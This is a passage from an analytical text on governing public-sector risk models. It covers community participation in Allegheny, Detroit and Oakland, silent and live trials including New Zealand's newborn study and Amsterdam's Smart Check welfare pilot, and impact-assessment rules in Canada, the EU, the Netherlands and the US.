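The argument is based on 22 documents about Allegheny's tool, facial recognition in Detroit and surveillance technology in Oakland. The two researchers each coded every document for how it presented the community's voice, what words it used for people's contributions, how it justified decisions, where it placed the community's views and what it left out. They settled disagreements by discussing them.

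They argue that Allegheny County treated professionals as "the community" and included families only as data. They found no official discussion of whether the tool mistakes poverty for danger to a child.

Detroit's police added facial recognition to the city's camera network in 2017, under a contract signed without public input or the city council's approval. Civil rights groups campaigned against it for years. At a council meeting in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty objected that Detroit was using the technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councillor replied in effect that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a claim about racial injustice as one preference to weigh against another.

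In 2021 Detroit passed an ordinance that required a public hearing and a council vote before the city could use new surveillance technology. It made an exception for "exigent circumstances" and let the police define them. Petty, an organiser who described herself as "beyond exhausted", saw the exception as a way around the rule. The researchers argue that asking people to speak and then giving no real answer harms them by wearing down their ability to act politically. This is plausible, but one organiser's exhaustion is weak evidence for it.

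### Why Oakland partly escaped

Oakland created a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, after residents organised against a surveillance centre at the city's port. A later ordinance bars the city from acquiring surveillance technology without the council's approval. The council must first consider the commission's recommendation and decide that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs.

Pandey and Saxena identify four features that Allegheny and Detroit lacked. The power to refuse existed in law before anyone proposed a particular technology, the reviewing body was independent of the police, the city had the burden of proof, and it had to report every year on the technologies it used.

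The commission only partly avoided this problem. It had nine volunteers and no full-time staff to obtain information from city departments. In 2021 a lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's office had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested.

The commission also has less power than the comparison suggests, because it makes recommendations and the elected council decides. In the table of forms above, it is closer to deliberation than to a power to stop, although the council can't act without hearing from it. That requirement still gives residents more power than Allegheny's meetings did, because the county could have gone ahead without holding any.

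### How far the documents support the argument

Pandey and Saxena read documents because interviews would show only what officials believe they did. This is a reasonable way to study what agencies put on record, but the argument depends on what people said in a meeting and whether it changed anyone's mind, and documents are weaker evidence of those.

The evidence from Allegheny has the largest gap. To show that an official record omitted an objection, the researchers need evidence that somebody raised it. Their documents include one from community groups in Detroit and one from community groups in Oakland, but all eight Allegheny documents come from the county or people it commissioned. The objection about poverty comes from separate research with affected families, which two of the tool's developers co-wrote. Perhaps someone raised it at the meetings and the county left it out, or perhaps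 nobody who would have raised it was there. Minutes of the meetings, or interviews with people who attended, could settle this.

The paper also quotes the county's description of the first three meetings but leaves out the three open ones. It identifies the stakeholders from the county's evaluation, but the county lists service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and the family court as people the evaluators interviewed in December 2016, which doesn't show who came to the meetings. The criticism that families were missing may well be correct, since the county lists organisations and not parents, but the documents don't prove it.

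In Detroit the objection was recorded. The researchers' source for the meeting is a radio station's report that quotes Petty, and their own summary lists opposition to renewing the contract among the things documented. The council heard the demand and voted against it. A better form for recording comments would not have helped the campaigners, who needed more votes or a stronger law.

The police workshop is a counterexample to part of the theory. Its organisers fixed the categories in advance and included "do not deploy". Four groups chose it for the prediction of reoffending, and their refusal and reasons are on record. The *Situate AI Guidebook* also asks agencies to write down the main arguments against a project. An agency can therefore offer refusal as an option if it wants to, although the workshop's ratings did not bind any police force.

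The paper relies mainly on the wording of Oakland's ordinance, and its case would be stronger with an example of a technology that the city had refused or changed. Detroit and Oakland were dealing with surveillance equipment, which a council can vote on when the police want to buy it. An agency may build a risk model from records it already holds and later change the target or the cut-off without buying anything, so a similar law for risk models would have to cover those changes too.

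By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had passed surveillance laws of this type. Researchers could count how many proposals each council rejected or altered, and compare the counts with those from similar cities that only hold public meetings.

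## Trial runs before full use, and the Amsterdam welfare pilot

Before fully adopting a model, an agency can run a trial to see how it performs on new cases, which past records and public meetings can't show. In a silent trial, the model scores real cases, but the scores don't influence decisions. Staff do act on the scores in a limited live pilot, but only for a few months or in a few offices.

### What each kind of trial can show

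Suppose the rent office runs a silent trial for three months and receives about 2,500 applications. The model picks the 250 with the highest scores, while investigators, who can't see the scores, choose 250 by hunch as before. The office soon learns whether the data arrive in time, whether the scores have drifted since training, and how many shift workers the model would flag.

But if only 50 applications are on both lists, nobody has opened the other 200 files that the model picked, so the office can't tell whether those flags were right. This is the selective labels problem again. The office can pay those 200 applicants on time and check their files afterwards. It should also check a random sample of the applications on neither list, or it won't know how many cases the model missed.

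A silent trial can't show what happens after an applicant is flagged. Investigators might treat flagged applicants as suspects or ignore the scores, and some applicants might drop a valid claim rather than hand over their bank statements. Weerts (2026) argues in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, that metrics are never enough to detect discrimination, partly because discrimination depends on how selection affects people and whether they can get a wrong decision corrected in time. The office would need a live pilot to learn about these effects, and real applicants would face the delays.

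If the model replaces the investigators' hunches for every application, the office also can't compare the model's choices with those the investigators would have made. The office could solve this by randomly assigning half of the applications to the old method, much as researchers in Colorado randomised access to a child-welfare score.

A pilot can also be hard to stop once an agency has invested in it. Rathenau Instituut's *Algoritmes afwegen* (2022) describes profiling pilots at Dutch benefit agencies that took two to three years to develop and began moving into regular use around the start of 2022. Before a pilot begins, an agency should therefore write down which results would end it. The same applies to DWP's live test on Universal Credit reviews.

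### A study of newborns in New Zealand

Even a silent trial can conflict with people's values. Rhema Vaithianathan, who later helped build Allegheny's tool, led a team that developed a model to predict child maltreatment for New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development. According to *Governing by Algorithm?* (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, 2022), the model used 132 facts, mostly about a child's caregivers, such as time on unemployment benefit or a criminal record. In 2012 the team tested it on past records of 57,986 children whose families had received benefits, and its AUC was 0.76. About one in eight of the children had a confirmed case of maltreatment by age five.

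In November 2014 the ministry sent its new minister, Anne Tolley, a plan for the next test. Officials would score children at birth, then check after two years which of them had come to harm. They would score 60,000 children, every child born in a year, according to RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015).

Tolley understood this to mean that officials would identify babies in danger and withhold help to see whether the model was right. She wrote "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats" on the paper, ordered the work to stop and released the paper with her note. After the story broke in July 2015, Jacinda Ardern, then the opposition's spokesperson on children, wrote in *Bennett’s legacy a test for Tolley* (2015) that the government had agreed to leave high-risk newborns without intervention. The Children's Commissioner understood the plan the same way and said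 no ethics committee would accept it.

People who had worked on the project gave a different account. The philosopher Tim Dare, who also reviewed Allegheny's tool, had reviewed this model for the ministry in 2012. In a newspaper article, Dare (2015) wrote that the children would have received the same services as if there had been no study. He quoted the ministry's assurance that agencies would have kept responding to every report of a child at risk. The plan's wording supports him. Officials proposed to observe the children's "outcomes and service contacts", which makes sense only if services continued. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin also conclude that the ministry did not intend to withhold anything. Vaithianathan wanted agencies to act on the scores sooner, because early help could stop a child's risks from accumulating.

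The minister had misread the plan, but her objection doesn't depend entirely on the misreading. Under the plan as Dare describes it, the ministry would have known which newborns its model rated most likely to be hurt, and would have treated them like any others for two years. Officials could reply that an untested score couldn't tell them whether a child was in danger. Acting on the scores would also have spoiled the test, because successful help would have made correct predictions look wrong. But this reply would have weakened as evidence came in. If many of the highest-scoring babies had been hurt in the first year, waiting through the second would have been hard to justify.

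A small change to the design would have avoided most of this problem. The ministry could have stored the data as they stood at each birth and calculated the scores two years later. The statistical results would have been the same, and nobody would have had the babies' scores during those two years without acting on them.

Some parents would still have objected to the use of their records. Dare accepted that getting everyone's consent was probably impossible. He also acknowledged that confirmed cases would miss some abuse, which a couple respected by their family doctor may be able to hide more easily than a couple on benefits. According to the Otago Daily Times article *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*, the ministry wanted the ethics committee to hear its application in secret, which would have left parents little chance to object.

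Tolley also had objections that changing the study would not have resolved. She told Bukowitz and O'Loughlin that she could not picture officials knocking on a door to tell a family it had a propensity for violence, and she thought communities already knew which families needed help. The ministry had commissioned three ethical reviews and three further reviews of the main one. But Brendan Boyle, its chief executive at the time, concluded that the ministry should have helped the minister understand the study before asking for support, and that an agency has to consult people early but with a proposal developed enough to discuss.

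Stopping the study also had a downside. In *The stakes are too high for this much stupidity*, Crampton complains that New Zealand drove away work that went on to protect American children, and cites a randomised trial, apparently the one in Colorado, in which hospital visits fell by a third. The tool in that trial scores children whom someone has already reported, so the result doesn't show that scoring every newborn would have helped. But Crampton is right that one minister's decision can end research for a whole country, and this decision rested partly on a misunderstanding that a conversation could have cleared up.

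### What Amsterdam wanted from Smart Check

Amsterdam ran both kinds of trial on a welfare model called Smart Check. When someone applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) cites a city adviser's figures showing that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

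Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as keeping people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

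Smart Check used 15 inputs, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, along with inputs such as postcode that might reveal them. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see which facts produced a score.

The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account by the Lighthouse Reports journalists who examined the model, identifies two weaknesses in these data. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. The cases were also unrepresentative, since more than half had the label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Earlier staff had chosen whom to investigate, so the data left out anyone they had overlooked.

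### The measure of fairness

The city decided to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, which this section calls the false-flag share. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that groups should bear that harm equally. The false-flag rate instead divides the number of people wrongly flagged by the number of group members who did not need investigating. The table uses Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of the model to show how much the choice of measure matters.

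| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False-flag share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-flag rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

These percentages are high because about half of the people in the data needed investigating. On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among people who had done nothing to warrant an investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. The city's measure makes the gap look smaller because the figures imply that 60% of non-Dutch applicants needed investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants. That left a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants whom the model could wrongly flag.

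The city rejected a third measure, the share of flags that are wrong, because it thought this was mostly about efficiency. As with COMPAS, no choice could have satisfied every measure, but the city's choice understated the complaint of applicants who had done nothing wrong.

### The Participation Council's advice

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including people on welfare and their advocates. In late 2021, city staff presented the model to the council and explained its inputs and how it would change their work. They then held two more meetings with the council. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop.

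openresearch.amsterdam, which carries the city's own summary of the project, lists three concerns. The council thought that inputs such as year of birth were discriminatory, that processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate, and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control.

The argument about proportion rested on the council's estimate that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. When fraud is that rare, even a fairly accurate model would probably flag mostly people who had committed none. The city could answer that it was looking for applications with errors, which are more common than fraud, so the two sides were partly disagreeing about what the model should detect.

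The city removed age and some other inputs but went ahead, and the council stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, told the journalists that there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to have agreed. He may be right, but concerns about proportion and democratic control are about policy, and removing a few inputs did not address them. The city's summary still describes citizen participation as crucial to the project.

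### Testing the model and the caseworkers

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested Smart Check on applications from the previous eleven months, and staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged. The city called this a pre-pilot, but it was in effect a silent trial. It avoided New Zealand's difficulty because a flag led only to a second look at the file, with no consequences for the applicant.

The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. These differences appeared even though the model did not use nationality or gender as inputs. According to Lighthouse Reports, Rotterdam never ran code to test whether its own model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

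Amsterdam then checked its caseworkers in the same way, which is even rarer. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, roughly the opposite of the model's bias. This gave the city a human baseline for judging the model. But city staff also decided which flags were correct, so if they judged some groups more harshly, the figures for both the model and the caseworkers would be distorted.

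### Reweighting the training data

The team expected to lose the project if it couldn't correct the model's bias, so it changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the training data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them with that label. The developers could give the cases these weights.

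| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy | 40 people × 1.25 = 50 | 60 people × 0.83 = 50 |
| Not investigation-worthy | 60 people × 0.83 = 50 | 40 people × 1.25 = 50 |

After weighting, half of each group has the label, so using other inputs to guess a person's nationality doesn't improve the model's predictions. Amsterdam's weights had a similar effect. The retrained model had almost equal false-flag shares for Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

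Lighthouse Reports found that the correction put full-time parents, whom the first version already wrongly flagged more often than other people, at an even greater disadvantage. The city had not checked for this. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart, who advised the city, warned that equal averages could also hide unfairness to smaller groups. For example, if the model wrongly flags 4 of 100 migrant men and 12 of 100 migrant women, the overall rate for migrants is 8%, which would look fair beside 8% for everyone else.

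An agency that repairs a model after a silent trial should test the new version on fresh applications before using it on anyone, because a correction tuned to one set of cases may fit quirks that other cases don't share.

### The live pilot

The pilot took place in spring and summer 2023, though sources disagree about the month it started. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, describes the procedure. The model flagged any application with a score above 0.56, and an employee checked whether it needed investigating. If so, a second employee investigated, and a third made the final decision. Staff handling unflagged applications could still refer them to investigators.

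The entry also lists advantages that the city expected, based on its earlier tests. It describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and as better than a staff member at judging which applications to investigate.

Accounts of what happened conflict.

| | City's summary | Journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people flagged | Fewer false flags | More people flagged, and more wrongly |
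| Finding applications that needed investigation | The model appeared to do better than the old method | Little or no better than caseworkers |
| Bias | Inconclusive | Reversed: more wrongful flags for women and Dutch nationals |

The journalists' evidence is more detailed than the city's summary, which gives conclusions without counts. The city could not legally share applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' code on the data and returned the totals, which they published. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement the journalists know of. The arrangement relied on trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

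Both accounts might be true if they count flags at different steps. Suppose caseworkers would have referred 112 of 1,600 applications for investigation, 60 of them needlessly. The model flags 200, the employee who checks them drops 100, and 45 of the remaining 100 turn out to be needless. The model has then flagged more applications than the caseworkers would have, and 145 of its flags are wrong, compared with their 60. But needless investigations have fallen from 60 to 45. This is a guess, which the city could confirm or refute by publishing the counts for each step.

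The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. The Pulitzer Center's story describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports' technical account says the model fully replaced the old process, which made a direct comparison impossible. If the technical account is right, the model's performance in the pilot can only be compared with caseworker figures from an earlier period.

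### Why the cut-off flagged so many

Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off was too low. About half of the cases in the training data were investigation-worthy, so a score of 0.56 was only slightly above average. Among ordinary applicants, the same score means much less. Suppose that 7% of them need investigating and that they otherwise resemble the training cases. The odds behind a score of 0.56 are 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, and the developers would have to multiply them by the odds for ordinary applicants:

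$$1.27 \times \frac{0.07}{0.93} \approx 0.096, \qquad \frac{0.096}{1 + 0.096} \approx 9\%$$

By the cut-off rule, investigating people with a 56% risk means treating a needless investigation as slightly worse than a missed case, while investigating people with a 9% risk means treating a missed case as about ten times worse. The city wanted to reduce needless investigations, so it probably would not have chosen the second ratio. The city could have corrected this by raising the cut-off, but that would not explain why the bias changed direction.

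### Why a small pilot may not settle bias

Chance might explain it. Suppose the pilot includes 800 applicants without errors in each of two groups, and the model wrongly flags 40 people in one group (5%) and 56 in the other (7%). The difference is 2 percentage points. Its 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{800} + \frac{0.07 \times 0.93}{800}} \approx 0.023$$

or about 2.3 points. The true difference could therefore plausibly be anything from −0.3 to 4.3 points. At one end, the model slightly favours the group that seems to be worse off. At the other, it wrongly flags that group nearly twice as often. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, the city would need about 2,200 error-free applicants in each group.

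Smart Check's pilot had fewer than 1,600 applications, some of which contained errors, so two equal groups would have had fewer than 800 each. Differences are even harder to detect when one group is small. With 200 people in the group at 7% and 600 in the group at 5%, the margin of error rises to 3.9 points, which is larger than the 2-point difference between the groups. The pilot could therefore hardly have tested de Zwart's concern about migrant women.

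Lighthouse Reports found that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, but gave no margin of error. The number of people needed to distinguish this gap from chance depends on how common wrongful flags were. If the rates were 5% for men and 6.1% for women, the city would need about 3,300 people in each group for the margin of error to be as small as the gap. If they were 20% and 24.4%, about 700 would be enough. Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. With eight independent comparisons and no real bias, there is a 34% chance that at least one will look statistically significant.

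"Inconclusive" may therefore be an accurate description of the city's bias analysis, but it doesn't mean the model was fair. The journalists were right that the burden had shifted among the people in the pilot, and those people bore it whether or not the pattern would have lasted.

### The decision to stop

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to abandon Smart Check because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown it was necessary. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced the end of the pilot. According to the city's summary, he stopped it because nobody could be certain the model would not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

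The city could have decided beforehand how large a gap in false-flag rates between groups it would tolerate and run a pilot big enough to rule out a larger one, though no trial could have given certainty. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months. If the city would tolerate a gap of one percentage point and the true false-flag rate was 5% in both groups, it would have needed about 3,650 error-free applicants in each. At the pilot's pace, that would have taken between 14 and 23 months, depending on when the pilot really began, even if the groups were equal in size and no applicant made an error.

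During that time, the city would have been investigating real people with a model it suspected of bias. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts says one can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred. This is true of the final treatment people receive, but the silent trial showed that the model flagged groups unequally, without harming anyone. Amsterdam could have run another silent trial for two years and used a shorter live pilot only to study how staff responded.

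### What the council, the tests and the pilot caught

| Check | What it found | What the city did |
|---|---|---|
| Participation Council | Risky inputs, disproportionate use of data, too little democratic control | Dropped some inputs and continued |
| Silent trial | More wrongful flags for men and people with a non-Western nationality | Reweighted the training data |
| Test of caseworkers | More wrongful flags for women and Dutch nationals | Promised a report, then postponed it several times |
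| Live pilot | Too many flags and a possible reversal of bias, by the journalists' account | Ended the project |

The council raised its objections more than a year before the pilot, without any statistics. It was right to expect bias, though it could not have known which groups the model would treat worse. It also complained that the whole exercise was disproportionate. None of the later tests could settle that complaint, so the council would have had grounds to oppose Smart Check even if it had performed perfectly in the pilot.

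The developers used the silent trial to measure the bias and correct it, but the same kind of evidence also made them too confident in the correction. In the live pilot, the good results on earlier applications did not carry over. Elected members of the city council could have debated the council's objections in 2022, but they heard about the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing them rather than asking them to decide, and later wondered whether the money could have paid for staff to contact people in person.

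### The return to caseworkers

When Amsterdam ended the pilot, it went back to relying on caseworkers, whom it had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objects that the city treated going back to them as if it were not a decision. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias.

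The objection is strong, particularly because the model reportedly treated women and Dutch nationals worse in the pilot, and caseworkers had treated the same groups worse. On that evidence, switching the model off did not remove the bias. But the evidence doesn't favour the model either, because the city had wanted a tool that was fairer and more accurate than its staff, and after the pilot it could not show that it had one.

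Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, was not surprised that the existing process was biased, and said the council had always called it discriminatory. The council's members opposed the model without defending the caseworkers. They wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, the duty to report every change in circumstances, and its own distrust of people on welfare.

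The city can still use what it learned about its staff. It could send a small random sample of applications to a second caseworker who doesn't know the first one's decision, and compare how often each group is wrongly flagged. This would need no predictive model, and it would give the city a better baseline for judging any model proposed later. De Zwart suggested using an algorithm instead to look for people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied.

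## Impact assessments required by governments

Amsterdam tested Smart Check voluntarily, but some governments require an impact assessment before an agency uses a system. The assessment is a documented review of the system's likely effects. The table compares four versions.

| | Canada | European Union | Netherlands | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who completes it | Federal departments | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Public bodies, by policy rather than statute | Federal agencies |
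| When | At the start of design and again before launch | Before first use, from December 2027 | Ideally before the agency commits to an algorithm | Before deployment |
| Must they consult affected people? | No | No | No | Where appropriate |
| What is public | The final results | A summary | Whatever the agency releases | Risk determinations and waivers |
| Can a bad result stop the system? | Only if senior officials or ministers refuse approval | Not by itself | Only if the agency decides to stop | Not by itself, but breaking the rules can |

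The Canadian and American rules bind only federal bodies, so they would not have applied to Allegheny County's screening tool, Wisconsin's dropout scores or Philadelphia's probation model.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's directive on automated decisions took effect in April 2019. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers even partial automation of decisions such as assessing applications for benefits and opening an investigation into someone's conduct. A federal rent office would have to comply even if an employee made every final decision.

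Under the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, a department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps it is taking to manage that risk. The risk answers can add up to 169 points, including 55 for the data and 52 for the effects on people. The mitigation answers can add up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system on one of four levels, from little impact (I) to very high impact (IV).

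Suppose the rent office has 95 risk points, which is 56% of the maximum and puts it at level III. If it also earns 62 mitigation points, its risk score falls to about 81, or 48%, which is level II. At level III, the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a human to make the final decision and the department's most senior official to approve the system. Neither requirement applies at level II, so the office could be exempt from these two safeguards because it promised others.

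A department could get the full deduction for mitigation without speaking to a single applicant. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consulted nobody could still earn 67 points, or 87%. The form asks whom the department consulted and what concerns they raised. The directive requires departments to consult lawyers and, from level II upwards, outside experts, but not the people whom the system will assess.

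The scoring guidance also includes a rule, harder to defend, that staff who don't know the answer to a question should select the option with the lowest score. This makes sense for mitigation questions, where the department loses points for not knowing, but on risk questions it lowers the department's risk score. A department that never checked whether its system works worse for some groups could get the same score as one that checked and found no problem.

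No score rules out a system, but at level IV the department needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, which could refuse. The other outside check is a review by experts, required at levels II to IV. The department must publish the review, or a summary of it, before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of proposed amendments, kept the approval rules for the top two levels and extended the experts' review to include the completed questionnaire.

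The directive exempts systems in a test environment, so a department could run a silent trial before completing the final assessment. The 2024 proposals would clarify that a trial version counts as being in use once it affects real clients. Under that definition, a live pilot like Amsterdam's would need a published assessment before it began.

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU's AI Act puts stricter rules on systems it classes as high-risk, including many that public authorities use to decide on benefits. *Article 27*, on the European Commission's website, requires public bodies to assess how such a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. Private companies that provide public services and some lenders and insurers must do the same. Systems for running critical infrastructure are exempt.

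The assessment has six parts. The agency describes how it will use the system, and for how long and how often. It identifies the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific harms they might suffer. It then describes how staff will oversee the system and what the agency will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The agency sends the results to the national authority that supervises AI systems. Article 27 doesn't require the agency to wait for a reply or to abandon a system with serious risks. The authority may have grounds to act under other parts of the Act. A separate article requires public authorities to enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, most of which is open to the public.

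Consultation is optional. Under *Recital 96*, agencies "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions asked the Commission to at least consult the public on the template that agencies will fill in (ENNHRI, 2025).

The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force a week earlier and postponed it. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets a new date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems of this kind. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

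An agency that launches a risk model in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before having to comply. It is also unclear what Article 27 would require of the agency in 2030, because the duty applies to the first use of a system, which would have happened years earlier. A regulator could reasonably read the 2030 deadline as requiring a late assessment.

The Omnibus also lets agencies avoid repetition by referring to or copying passages from the data protection impact assessment, which EU law already requires for risky uses of personal data. But that assessment is mostly about whether an agency may process people's information and how it will keep it safe, so the rent office could give excellent answers about encryption and storage periods while predicting the wrong outcome.

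The European Commission listed the template for Article 27 as still under preparation. In the meantime, agencies can use voluntary guides such as ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights.

### The Dutch assessment

The Netherlands had a similar instrument before the AI Act. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment for the interior ministry, which published it in 2021. It guides a discussion among people with different roles, such as managers, lawyers and data scientists, who write down their answers as they go.

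The discussion has four parts. The team first explains why it wants an algorithm and what it hopes to achieve. It then examines the data and the algorithm, followed by how staff will use the output. Finally, it determines which fundamental rights the algorithm would affect, how seriously, and whether the aim justifies the interference. The Canadian form, which uses points and levels, does not require a department to answer that last question. A team that considers the question seriously may decide to stop, but nobody outside the agency can make it do so.

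In 2022 the lower house of the Dutch parliament adopted a motion to make such an assessment compulsory before public bodies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. The motion doesn't bind agencies as a law would, but Article 27 will legally require Dutch agencies to carry out assessments from December 2027. Amsterdam carried out a human rights assessment of Smart Check without being legally required to, but it ended the project because of the pilot.

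### The US rules for high-impact AI

In the United States, the requirement comes from a memorandum by the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president. AGORA's *Memo 25-21*, an entry in an archive of AI policies, dates it to 3 April 2025. The memorandum replaced one that was about a year old, and a later one could replace it just as quickly because the requirement is not in a statute.

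In the memorandum, OMB directs agencies to apply minimum risk management practices to "high-impact AI". These include testing before deployment, a written impact assessment, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and the costs. An official must also accept the remaining risk. Agencies had a year to put the practices in place.

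The effect of these requirements depends heavily on which systems they cover. Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, a law firm's summary, quotes the memorandum's definition, which covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency could argue that a score which only sends a file to an investigator is not a principal basis, because the investigator makes the decision. DWP used much the same reasoning when it played down the risk of discrimination in its advances model. Canada's directive leaves less room for this argument because it covers systems that only assist a decision.

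The American rules are the strictest of the four about agencies that don't comply. According to the National Law Review, an agency must stop or pause a high-impact system that fails to meet the minimum requirements. But an agency can meet them with an assessment that describes serious risks, if somebody accepts those risks. It can also get a waiver from its own chief AI officer, but must then publish the waiver and a justification. Limited pilots are exempt under certain conditions, so a trial like Amsterdam's might not be subject to the rules at all.

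### Would the forms have caught the hospital model?

Hospitals used ImpactPro to find patients who were ill, but it predicted patients' healthcare costs. Suppose a hospital had to complete all four assessments before anyone had discovered the racial bias, and its staff answered honestly. For each assessment, the table paraphrases the question closest to the problem and gives an answer the staff might have given.

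| Assessment | Closest question | Honest answer that raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | How well does the system perform for clients with different personal characteristics? | Equally well, because Black and White patients with the same score go on to cost about the same |
| EU | What specific harms might the affected groups suffer? | A patient whose score is too low might miss extra support |
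| Netherlands | What assumptions and biases do the data contain, and how will you correct for them? | The claims data cover all insured patients, and the model does not use race |
| United States | Are the data of good quality and suited to the system's purpose? | The claims are accurate, and they predict future costs well |

The Canadian answer is the most troubling because it is based on a real result from Obermeyer and colleagues. A hospital that followed the instructions and checked for bias would have produced evidence that the model was fair.

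The Dutch assessment has the best chance of exposing the fault. The team has to state its goal in the first part and discuss the assumptions behind its data in the second, so "find patients who need care" and "healthcare costs" might appear a few pages apart. A doctor taking part could object that some patients are ill but cost little. However, the assessment does not prompt the team to compare its goal with its data.

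The AI Act does address the central problem, but in Article 10 rather than Article 27. Article 10 requires the provider, usually the company that develops a high-risk system, to examine its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. An honest provider that used costs to measure need would have to state that assumption. The hospital that buys the system might never see that statement. Article 27 requires the hospital to take account of the information the provider supplies, so the hospital's assessment may miss the assumption unless the provider mentions it in the instructions. An agency that builds its own model is also the provider and has to comply with both articles.

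Canada's proposed amendments would require departments to publish an explanation of each system's output, with whatever people need to know to interpret it. Whether this would reveal a misalignment depends on how the department words the explanation. An outsider could quickly spot the problem in "the score predicts what a patient will cost", but probably wouldn't if the department wrote "the score identifies high-risk patients", which is how such tools are usually described. Allegheny County's description of its score as a likelihood of harm is an example of the second kind of wording.

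Adding one question would improve all four forms: which recorded outcome does the model predict, how does it differ from what the agency wants to know, and for whom is the difference largest? This is a short version of the oracle exercise in Coston and colleagues' protocol. Canada's form already has 106 questions, so adding this one would not make it much longer.

### What is known about completed assessments

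There is no good evidence that a required assessment has changed or stopped a public agency's risk model. Most of the existing evidence is about the quality of the forms and of the people who fill them in.

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examines one completed Canadian assessment, of a tool that reads and assesses employee reviews. The assessment begins with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision are very high, with no room to elaborate. The form asks only about the general type of training data, and the completed assessment contains little discussion of why the tool might produce bad results. A reader could learn whether the department considered the stakes high or low, but not whether the tool measured anything worth measuring. A single case doesn't show how typical such answers are, especially since the questionnaire has changed over the years.

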